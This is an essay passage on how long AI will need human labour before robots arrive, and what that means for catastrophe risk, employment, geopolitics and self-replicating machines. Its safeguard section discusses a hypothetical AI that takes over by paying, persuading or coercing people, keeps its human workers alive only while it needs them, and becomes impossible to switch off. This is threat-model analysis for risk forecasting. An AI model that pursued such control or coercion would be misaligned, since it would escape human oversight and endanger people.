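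Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of work behind it, record which tasks people and machines do, and track how the number of essential people changes. If her forecast is right, machines should take over more of those tasks in the next few years. She would expect a longer wait for robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also watch for improvements in robot hands and track how fast factories make humanoids.

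Lee would watch the number of humanoids too, along with their cost and how easily people can repair them. But more automation wouldn't necessarily change his mind. If companies mainly bought specialised machines and hired people to carry parts to them, he would see that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count those machines as progress, because they would still reduce the number of people AI needed.

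### Dependence on people as a safeguard

AI that needed people to keep its power stations running would destroy itself by killing everyone. Cotra therefore thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to deliberately wipe out humanity and survive. As long as AI depended on people, an AI with long-term plans would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

A long gap could also give people time to find out whether they can trust AI before it has millions of bodies. They could test it, correct it, or limit the number of robots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some support to the idea that extra time would help. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid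 progress leaves less time to adapt.

In the survey's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI only assists workers. The survey had no scenario with highly capable AI but without capable robots, so its results can't show how much of the rapid scenario's extra risk came from the robots.

AI could still gain a great deal of power without robots. It could pay, persuade or threaten people, or gain influence in the companies and governments that already direct their work. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. This dependence would protect only the people the AI needs, and the AI might keep them alive without treating them well.

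The safeguard would weaken as the number of essential people fell. An AI that needed 50 million workers would have to keep much of the world economy going, and many of those workers could refuse to help. If it needed only 5,000, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. People might not notice when the number had fallen that far. She expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots do much of the work, and nobody knows whether AI could replace the remaining people.

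People and AI would probably depend on each other. People could in principle stop a dangerous AI by refusing to maintain its data centres, but if hospitals and food suppliers relied on the same AI, switching it off might kill many people. Companies would also have commercial reasons to keep building robots, so AI might become self-sufficient without anyone intending it.

Accidents and attacks wouldn't have to wait for robots either. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes. AI's dependence on people does little to prevent an accident, or an attack by someone using AI as a tool.

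The argument from dependence therefore supports, at most, the conclusion that a long gap would make deliberate extinction less likely while it lasted. It gives much less reassurance about AI gaining control. Cotra herself says people shouldn't wait for obviously self-sufficient AI before taking measures to align and control it.

### Office jobs and manual jobs

A long gap would at first be hardest on desk workers. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expect large falls in American employment for lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers over the next decade. They expect only a mild decline for teachers, because parents and schools will still want a person in the classroom. They also expect trade schools and community colleges to award more qualifications, and the number of four-year degrees to fall modestly.

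In the same forecasts, robots begin to displace more warehouse workers by 2035, so manual work is not safe for long. Some factory jobs might go even sooner. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists ranked assemblers and machine operators near the bottom for job growth to 2030, along with clerical workers. Much factory work is repetitive enough for machines without general intelligence, so a plumber may keep a job longer than an assembly-line worker.

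The expected losses are modest overall. Forecasters on Metaculus expect American employment to be 0.5 per cent below its 2025 level in 2030 and 4 per cent below it in 2035. US government projections show it growing by about 3 per cent over a decade, so the forecasters expect AI to eliminate roughly 7 per cent of jobs. One of them notes that employment in photographic processing took from 2010 to 2015 to halve, even though digital cameras had made most of the work unnecessary.

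In another set of Metaculus forecasts, 28 forecasters expect about 40 per cent of the American population to have a job five years after AGI, compared with about 60 per cent today. If AGI arrived in November 2030, as Metaculus's median suggests, a third of jobs would be lost by late 2035, rather than the 4 per cent in the other forecast. Different people answered the two questions, and many of them may expect AGI to come later, but the forecasts are still hard to reconcile.

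Pay for physical work could fall before it rose, because former office workers would compete for the same jobs. Suppose an economy has equal numbers of office and manual workers, and 40 per cent of the office workers move into manual jobs. If total pay for manual work stayed the same, each manual worker would earn 29 per cent less. In Bara's example, total pay for physical work grows by about 10 per cent a year after AI takes over cognitive work, so individual pay would recover in about three and a half years. With slower growth, the recovery could take much longer, and people who couldn't do physical work wouldn't benefit from it.

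### Power between countries

Once machines could do all the work, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Binder calculates that if industrial output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. The leading country could then make more weapons of every kind, and a country with few people could outproduce a much more populous one.

The same head start would be worth far less during a long wait for robots. If output took seven years to double because people still did the physical work, a two-year lead would give a country only about 22 per cent more output. Its AI might still give it far better software, intelligence gathering and military planning.

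A long gap could therefore help a country that is good at manufacturing but behind in AI. Suppose country A develops superintelligence two years before country B, but then needs eight years to build a large robot industry, while B needs only four. Counting from when A develops superintelligence, B has its robots in year 6 and A in year 8. If better AI cut both building times to a quarter, A would have its robots in year 2 and B in year 3, so A's lead in AI would be decisive.

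China has some of B's advantages, including its lead in making humanoids and, according to Epoch AI, faster factory building. But B's advantage depends on getting advanced AI at all, and A might use its two years to restrict chip exports or damage B's computer systems. A could also offer to share its AI in return for robots.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. Its government could override local objections and order companies to build factories, which would help most while land, permits and human labour were scarce. But it could also order companies to build the wrong things, and democracies have moved quickly in emergencies too, as in the Second World War.

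Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. An economy that grows at about 2.3 per cent a year does take 30 years to double. But a country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would have twice as many weapons, not weapons 30 years more advanced. Doubling output is much closer to a 30-year lead if the growth comes from better technology.

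Governments might also treat their own citizens differently. Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. He compares a fully automated country to a state that lives on oil money and can ignore its people. While robots remained scarce, governments would still need electricians, builders and soldiers, so those groups would keep some political power even if many office workers lost theirs.

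The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that, after rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Panel members who expected more such cases mentioned better surveillance, censorship and repression. Surveillance and censorship depend mostly on software, so a wait for robots would give only partial protection against authoritarianism.

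### Replicators other than robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and laboratory robots to develop microscopic, partly biological machines. These could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and Cotra imagines that AI might eventually run inside them. If this worked, the supply of gearboxes and the quality of robot hands would not limit AI's growth.

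Living things, such as the fruit flies in Forethought's estimate, show that fast self-replication is physically possible. A fly has eyes, wings and a nervous system, so fast replication isn't limited to very simple things. If one milligram of flies doubled every three days and never ran out of food, they would weigh a tonne after 90 days.

But the flies would run out of food. They live on sugar and yeast, and the energy in that food came from plants that spent months collecting sunlight. A replicator that had to supply an industrial economy would need to gather its own energy and materials, or use food that people and other living things also need. Flies also can't smelt copper or make computer chips, so how fast they breed doesn't show that something able to do those jobs could copy itself as quickly.

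The existence of flies also doesn't show that anyone could design such a machine soon. Lee compares the problem with flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch as well, even though they have always had living birds to study. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to make radically different machines, though perhaps only after decades.

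Cotra expects discoveries of this kind to come much faster, and thinks a very low probability for this route is hard to justify. But early experiments would depend on human technicians and ordinary laboratory equipment, so AI would still need people while developing a replacement for them. If it succeeded, the gap could end while humanoid robots were still rare, so anyone judging AI's independence by the number of humanoids would miss the change.
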